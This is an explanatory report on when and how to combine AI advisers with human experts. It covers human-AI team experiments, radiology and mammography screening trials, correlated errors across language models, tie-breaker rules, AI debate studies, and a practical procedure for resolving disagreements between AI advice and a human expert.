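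These results do not justify removing people wherever the AI scores higher. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, but a person may be there for other reasons, such as hearing an applicant's objection. Many participants were students or people recruited online rather than experts. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or bank.

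The experiments also mostly tested one way of working together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than people or AI alone, but with so few results the gain could be due to chance.

About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. For tasks such as writing text or making images, the estimated gain was 0.19, but its confidence interval included zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract may therefore benefit more than one who uses it to decide whether a contract is valid.

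The experiments are also old. AI systems have improved since 2023 and probably now outperform people on many tasks where people used to be stronger. An organisation should compare its experts with its current system on its own cases, and do so again whenever it changes the system.

### Experts need to learn how their cases turned out

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (posted December 2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told which answers were right.

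Ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Combinations in those conditions scored 0.12 against the better party, compared with −0.17 without that feedback. The evidence for a difference is tentative, because the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) runs from −0.01 to 0.69.

Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI also explained its answers. The average effect size for human-AI combinations was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback and 0.30 with both, though the second estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people may need to see some explained answers turn out to be wrong before they can use explanations to spot errors.

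No experiment in the set randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. The experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Even so, telling experts how their cases turned out takes little effort and is unlikely to do harm.

Learning from mistakes is harder in practice than in a laboratory. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy that a patient she referred had cancer, but may never learn that a patient she sent home had it too. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. Experts in such jobs see only some of their mistakes unless someone looks for the rest.

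### Why good AI advice did not help radiologists

Experts can fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, and varied whether they saw an AI system's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five senior chest specialists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance.

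The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also made radiologists less accurate, on average, in cases where they were already confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to the radiologists' habits of underweighting the AI's evidence and counting twice what both had taken from the same X-ray. Their model of these habits can be written in terms of odds:

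new odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. For a perfect reasoner, d and b are both 1, and the strength counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The best estimates for the radiologists were 0.88 for d and 0.26 for b, and the radiologists treated all of the AI's evidence as new.

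Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is four times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy. If the prediction is based on something she missed, her odds should rise to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If it is based only on the same shadow, she should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

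Telling an expert to trust the AI more would improve her answer if the AI has found something new, but would otherwise make it worse. She needs to know what the AI's prediction is based on. In an interview summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, said that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes be a better partner if it uses information the person doesn't already have.

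### Giving each case to one party

If experts combine their own judgement with the AI's so badly, an organisation could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the prediction. They assumed a radiologist's time cost $10 a case and the AI cost nothing.

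The best way to divide X-rays between the AI and radiologists depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 a case compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone.

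If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, this result would change, because many more cases would then go to a radiologist with AI help. The argument for separating people and AI therefore depends on how people use advice now, and better training could weaken it.

A fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports the same approach. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send the remaining statements to people. Showing those people the AI's uncertain assessments added almost nothing. The researchers predicted the accuracy of five policies, then tested them with participants, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

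They also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced the GPT-4o they had used. The fact-checkers would still receive a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and would make the results only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Anyone paying them would probably stop using them for this task.

The main argument for involving experts is that they know things the AI does not. In the radiology experiment, the AI saw only the X-ray. A cloudy patch could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the cause is probably pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, the radiologists rated a condition as more likely when it was present, so they were using information that the prediction did not contain.

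This reply is correct, but clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates only about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. The experiment also used an image classifier from 2019, and a current model can read a patient's notes as well as the X-ray. Experts keep their advantage when they have useful information that isn't in the record, such as a patient's hesitation when asked about alcohol. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

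When the cases are split, no expert sees those where the AI is confident and wrong, so the organisation has to check a sample of the automated decisions. Some laws also do not let software decide alone. Where people must make every decision, the fact-checking experiment supports showing them the AI's assessment, since they did significantly worse without it. Reducing the assessment to three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as giving the exact probability.

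### Using AI to decide how many experts to consult

A method tested in Swedish breast screening saves experts' time without leaving any case to the AI alone. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support.

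In the AI group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 and above.

If a tenth of examinations score 10, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction in the trial's interim results was 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Most of the reduction comes from dropping the second reader for women at lower risk.

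Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so false alarms did not increase.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The group screened with AI had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 in the group screened without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not establish a decrease.

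Screening can detect a larger share of cancers partly by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble, which does not help the patient. But detection improved for invasive cancers and not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, so extra harmless findings probably do not explain most of the improvement.

The Swedish trial's result is compatible with the British eye-tracking experiment, in which readers with AI missed many of the cancers the AI had failed to mark. The British researchers had filled their test set with such cancers, which are rare in ordinary screening. The Swedish trial counted them along with all the cancers the AI helped to find, and the overall effect was good even if some women were worse off because the software had missed their cancer.

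The trial tested the risk score and the marks on the image together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so a health service that wanted to drop the remaining radiologist for low-risk women would need another trial.

Other organisations could ration their experts' time in the same way. An insurer could have one claims specialist read every disputed claim and a second specialist read the 10% that its software scores as hardest. The method depends on how well the score ranks the cases, so the insurer should first check whether specialists' past mistakes were mostly in claims with high difficulty scores.

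### Where experts still lead

Experts remain better than AI at some judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

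Four researchers separately scored each group of proposals, which an AI model had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. A model that guessed would agree with the researchers on half of these pairs, and each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 was therefore only narrowly above chance, and almost every other model could not be distinguished from chance.

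The human figure is less certain than it looks. Baig and colleagues estimated it by picking a researcher's score at random for each proposal, so the two scores in a pair could come from different people. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used little computation and could not search the web.

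The design also favours people, because it treats whatever confident researchers preferred as the right answer, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If the researchers share a mistaken preference, a model that avoids the mistake will score worse. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

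Results on a related task look better for AI. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas from 12 fields. The experts' scores correlated with each other at an average of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The exception was soundness, on which the model matched the experts less well than they matched each other, although the experts also disagreed with each other most on soundness.

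The two results may differ because the tasks were different. A judge who can tell good ideas from bad in general will do well at scoring a wide mix of them, but in many TASTE pairs both proposals answered the same research question, so the judge had to make finer distinctions. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. A research manager could use a model to discard the weakest ideas and ask experts about the rest.

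Experts also often disagree with each other. Researchers in the TASTE project agreed an estimated 53% of the time before discussion, counting judgements at every level of confidence. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. For this kind of judgement, an arbiter should ask the expert how confident they are, and consult a second expert if the first is not very confident.

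### Why a layperson with the same AI is no substitute

An untrained person cannot replace the expert by asking a chatbot, even one that would do well on the expert's exam. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios. Each person had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

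When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for people using the models. The models' answers gave the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them. People with a chatbot did no better on either measure than people without one.

Much of the chatbot's knowledge got lost in the conversation. People left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and when the chatbot suggested several conditions, they often failed to pick the right one. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

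Doctors seem to get more from the same kind of tool, probably because they know which details to type in and can recognise a poor answer. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors with access to a language model scored much higher than those without it, though the two trials used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. The British trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now out of date. A newer chatbot may ask better questions, but it still depends on the patient to notice and report the symptom.

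This matters when an organisation chooses its reviewers. If the bakery owner's nephew asks the same AI feature about the car and gets the same reply, she has not had a second opinion. Like her, he doesn't know that the cost of a car might need to be spread over several years, so he would not think to ask about it.

### Experts can lose the skill they are there for

Regular use of AI may also make experts worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before the clinics introduced it with those from the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

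The clinics were busier in the second period, so doctors' fatigue might explain part of the fall. The study also doesn't show whether the effect lasts or how quickly a doctor would recover. The result is still a warning for any organisation that plans to rely on its experts when the AI fails. If those experts have lost skill, their catch rate will fall, and a review that was worth its fee under the threshold formula may no longer be.

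As a precaution, Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School suggests having experts work without AI from time to time, in an interview summarised by Wharton Human AI Research. A screening clinic could turn off the software for one session a month and compare each radiologist's results with earlier ones. To protect patients, it could use old mammograms whose outcomes are known.

### Choosing an expert

Suppose a town council's AI adviser concludes from photographs that a footbridge will be safe for another five years, and the council wants an engineer to review that conclusion. The engineer should be able to judge the bridge without the AI, have information the AI lacked, and be free to disagree with it.

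Qualifications are a reasonable start, but the council can also test the engineer's unaided judgement. It could give the engineer the records of ten bridges that other engineers later took apart or repaired, and ask which were unsafe. Someone who guessed would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Ten bridges are enough to identify an engineer who cannot do the job, but too few to distinguish a good engineer from an excellent one.

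Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work on their radiologists in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained from AI help. Radiologists with a more accurate idea of how often they were right gained more. The council can check this by asking how confident the engineer is in each of the ten answers. An engineer who says "90% sure" every time but is right on six of the ten bridges is unlikely to know when to overrule the AI.

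The council should then pay for a site visit and give the engineer the repair records as well as the photographs. Rust inside a joint may not show in a picture, and the AI may not have known that the river flooded in March or that the council has started sending a heavier snowplough across the bridge. If the engineer sees only the photographs the AI used, any agreement between them is partly the same evidence counted twice. The engineer should also write down an estimate before reading the AI's report.

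An engineer's freedom to disagree with the AI depends mostly on who pays the engineer and for what. The company that sold the council its software should not choose the engineer. The fee should be the same whether the engineer confirms or rejects the AI's answer, and it should cover the extra hours needed to explain a rejection. In the Wharton interview, Gérard Cachon, an operations professor there, warned that motivating people to inspect AI output gets more expensive as the AI improves, because careful work rarely finds anything. An engineer paid $50 a bridge to review a system that is nearly always right is likely to stop visiting the bridges before long.

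## Deciding when AI advisers and people disagree

Asking two more AI advisers about a bridge costs far less than sending an engineer to inspect it. But agreement among all three is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes, so it doesn't necessarily settle the question.

### When three AI advisers agree

Suppose three AI advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. They therefore agree in 73.0% of cases, and their shared answer is wrong in 0.1 / 73.0 of those, or about 0.14%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for K independent advisers who are each right with probability p:

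chance that a unanimous answer is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

Now suppose a shared fault misleads all three advisers in 5% of cases, perhaps because they all learned an outdated tax rule from the same websites. Each adviser is still right 90% of the time overall, so in the other 95% of cases each is right 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7% of the time. If their remaining mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 0.95 × 0.947³ = 80.8% of cases. All three are wrong in the 5% of cases with the shared fault, plus about 0.01% by coincidence. They therefore agree in 85.8% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong 5.01 / 85.8, or about 5.8%, of the time, more than forty times the rate for independent advisers.

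| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared fault in 5% of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Split two to one | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |
| Chance that the majority is wrong in a split | 10% | 5.3% |

The advisers with the shared fault agree more often, so they look more dependable to a user who cannot check the answers. In this example, their unanimous answer is slightly less reliable than a two-to-one majority, because they can disagree only when the shared fault is absent. Real faults seldom mislead every adviser so completely, so this result is not a reason to seek disagreement. When advisers are independent, a two-to-one majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single adviser, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority's votes.

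Splits are also normal in large panels. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. A user who distrusts a panel whenever it splits would distrust a very good one most of the time.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

In the shared-fault example, the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Researchers have measured similar values in real systems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine families and found an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mix of standard benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one.

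Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses when errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

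effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 models and a correlation r of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be defensible, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs.

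Legal questions show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user can't tell which one by counting votes.

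The correlation was even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that even when there was no single correct answer, sixteen models' answers were about as varied as those of 1.7 independent models.

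Two panels of models can also have the same average correlation between pairs but differ in how often all their models fail together. Suppose three advisers each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and any two of them share 20 errors. All three are wrong together 20 times if every pair shares the same 20 errors, but never if each pair shares a different 20. The correlation between pairs is 0.11 in both cases. Chen tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a joint failure.

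Choosing advisers from different companies helps less than people might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁·p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

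Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For these figures, Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two advisers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing them with advisers that each accept 15%, at the original correlation of 0.36, reduces that share to 6.8%. A user with a limited budget should therefore look for a more accurate adviser before looking for one whose errors are less correlated. Choosing more accurate advisers may raise the correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large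 Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, though they also make fewer mistakes overall.

A second AI adviser can still be worth asking. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models is more useful the more their errors differ, but that it cannot reveal errors they all share. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality. Users who want a second AI opinion should therefore ask a different model, and treat agreement as mild support.

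Users can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this check found between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the test. It cannot find errors where a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

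### What people do with several AI advisers

People who read the advice add errors of their own. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments with 348 people, 260 of whom received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Those with advisers first answered alone, then read each adviser's prediction and explanation and answered again. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases.

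Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Differences on the reoffending task could have been due to chance. Five advisers brought no further benefit on any task, and when they split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

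People who had the right answer usually abandoned it when all three advisers gave the wrong one. On the income task, they kept their answer only 21% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, but 60% of the time when one adviser dissented. The figures were 42% and 75% for the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% for the dating task.

Part of the difference is reasonable. Each question had only two possible answers, so when someone was right and the majority was wrong, the dissenting adviser agreed with that person, which gave them evidence for their answer as well as encouragement. Unanimity also helped people who started out wrong. On the income task, they switched to the correct answer 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, but only 46% of the time when two of the three did.

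People may resist a panel of AI advisers better in their own field. The participants lived in Asia and answered in Japanese, and the income task used American census data from the 1990s, so they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. The advisers were also simple statistical models, with explanations written by GPT-4o. In a follow-up experiment, giving the advisers human names, faces and a conversational tone made no difference to accuracy.

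People can also see a disagreement and make no use of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. Everyone saw the assessment based on both, and half also saw the other two.

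Seeing that the partial verdicts disagreed made no difference, and people overrode wrong advice about 46% of the time either way. When the verdicts agreed, seeing this made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. They overrode wrong advice 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the agreement was hidden.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right. The participants did not know this, and in ordinary use agreement usually is a useful sign. But all the verdicts came from the same model, so they were likely to share its mistakes. The participants also had no instructions for handling a conflict. An organisation that shows its staff two AI assessments should decide beforehand what to do when the assessments differ, such as having a colleague look at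 the case.

### Letting a second person break ties

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule under which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person settles their disagreements.

The rule's accuracy is easy to calculate if everyone's mistakes are unrelated. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI:

accuracy with a tie-breaker = h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

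The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the person, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI.

For ordinary advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final choice, the formula is:

accuracy with advice = h·a + h·(1 − a)·r + (1 − h)·a·u

Here r is how often people reject wrong advice when their first answer was right, and u is how often they accept correct advice when their first answer was wrong. The formula assumes that people always keep their answer when the AI gives the same one.

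Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tie-breaker rule would be right in 91.2% of cases. But Berger and colleagues found that tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and against a wrong one only 47% of the time. Using those rates instead of 80% for the tie-breaker lowers the rule's accuracy to 85.7%. People who received advice in the ordinary way accepted 34% of correct advice that contradicted them and rejected 80% of wrong advice. Those rates would give 83.4% accuracy.

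| | Both right at first | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Correct final decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of all cases | 68% | 12% | 17% | |
| Tie-breaker, unrelated mistakes | 68.0 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 91.2% |
| Tie-breaker, measured rates | 68.0 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 85.7% |
| Ordinary advice, measured rates | 68.0 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 83.4% |

The gap between 91.2% and 85.7% arises largely because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. At the measured rates, the rule is only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which is right 85% of the time, and ordinary advice is less accurate than both. These rates are averages over tasks where people and AI systems had accuracies other than those used here, so a hospital or bank should measure its own rates. In the remaining 3% of cases, the person and the AI are both wrong, and neither method corrects the error.

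Berger and colleagues compared the two methods on ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopy images, false headlines, deepfake videos and other subjects. The tie-breaker rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. However, the researchers only simulated the rule, by pairing answers that people had given without AI. A real tie-breaker who knows that a colleague disagrees with a machine may decide differently.

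Second opinions cost money, and the person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the worked example, they disagree in 29 of 100 cases, and the rule produces about 2.3 more correct decisions than ordinary advice. If each second opinion costs $20, each additional correct decision costs about $250. That is a low price for a correct cancer diagnosis, but far too much to spend on sorting a customer review correctly.

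The rule's main weakness is that it was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. People who had seen wrong advice usually stuck to their own correct answer, while tie-breakers often made the same mistake as the AI. When the AI was right, the rule was about 10 points more accurate. The AI systems were right 77% of the time, so in 100 cases the rule would gain about eight correct decisions and lose just under three. On these figures, ordinary advice would be the better choice if wrongly following the AI does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

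The rule also depends on people being competent at the task. In one dataset, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Someone with that accuracy adds little as a tie-breaker. In three comparisons on this task, people did better with advice that came with an explanation.

Berger and colleagues estimate that, for the least accurate third of decision-makers, pairing them with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 17 points compared with ordinary advice. A hospital could let junior doctors make the first judgement and save its senior doctors for disputed cases. The senior doctor should receive the scan without the two earlier answers, since the tie-breakers in these data judged each case without seeing anyone else's answer.

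### Two AI advisers arguing opposite sides

If no second person is available, an arbiter could ask two AI advisers to argue against each other. Researchers call this method debate. They hope it will help people judge questions beyond their own knowledge, because each adviser has a reason to expose the other's errors. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

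*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate instead of two, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

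The improvement is encouraging, but the final score is low, given that tossing a coin would be right half the time. The debate group had also started below that level, which left more room for improvement. Confidence helped show which judgements to trust. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group.

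Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy didn't improve when people discussed the question after reading the debate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it), so a committee can collect written votes instead of meeting.

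Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. An organisation that wants to use debate cannot assume that a cheaper AI model can replace the human judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. After a debate, people with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 percentage points more accurate than after hearing one adviser. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which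 was not statistically significant.

In the same experiment, a single wrong adviser could persuade people to abandon the right answer. In the 140 sessions where someone started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

Outside these experiments, few advisers argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic comparison, called open consultancy, in which the AI gives the answer it would normally give. They told 192 people that the model was right most of the time but not always, and each person discussed four difficult questions with it. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers.

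The arguments for both sides did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who did not and 75% for the model alone. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they made people less willing to follow it in general, which offset some of the benefit when the model was right. In a second experiment, structured guidance on how to research a question online did not help overall either.

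Debate therefore looks most useful when the arbiter already has a reason to doubt the advice, such as a conflict between two advisers. If an adviser is usually right and nobody has contradicted it, asking it to argue the other side of every answer will produce many good arguments for wrong conclusions.

### A procedure for disagreements

Suppose a couple want to remove the wall between their kitchen and dining room. They send photographs to two AI advisers, and both reply that the wall isn't load-bearing. Their builder, who has been in the house, says it holds up the bedroom floor.

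The couple should treat the two AI advisers' agreement as little more than one opinion against the builder's, because both advisers saw the same photographs and probably learned from similar material. The builder has seen more of the house but would earn more from a job that needs a steel beam. Neither fact shows who is right, so the couple have to look at the question itself.

Before rereading the AI's advice, each person should write down an answer, a reason and a level of confidence. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and if both people write it, thinking harder will not settle the matter. People who know something about the subject gain more from this step, because their answer is independent evidence only if they form it before seeing the advice. In an organisation, everyone involved should write down an answer before any discussion.

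To find the exact point of dispute, the couple should ask each adviser which fact would change the answer if it turned out differently. The AI advisers reply that the wall looks thin and hollow, so it is probably a partition. The builder says that in houses of this age, the floor joists (the beams under the floorboards) often rest on a wall like this one, even if it is thin. They may well agree that the wall is thin, but they disagree about whether anything rests on it.

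The point of dispute determines who can settle it.

| What they disagree about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical fact | Do the joists rest on the wall? | Lifting a floorboard |
| The content of a document | Does the lease allow the work? | Reading the lease |
| A technical judgement | How large a beam would the opening need? | An engineer's calculation |
| Values | Is a bigger kitchen worth losing the dining room? | The couple's own decision |

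Disputes over values and disputes over facts are easy to confuse, because advisers can share someone's values and still recommend the opposite choice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers that discussed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants most often (40% of the time) chose to consult an adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Such an adviser might recommend the promotion to a parent who puts family first, because the money would help the children. They would then disagree about how much the money would help, which the parent can check against the household budget.

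If the dispute really is about values, consulting more AI advisers or experts will not resolve it. The person who has to live with the result should decide, or whoever has the authority to decide for the people affected.

The couple should look for evidence that would settle the disagreement, and agree beforehand what each possible finding would mean. If the joists run across the top of the wall and rest on it, the wall carries the floor and the builder is right. If they run parallel to the wall, it does not carry the floor, though it could still support another wall or part of the roof. The couple would learn more from lifting one floorboard, which takes an hour, than from ten more AI opinions based on the same photographs.

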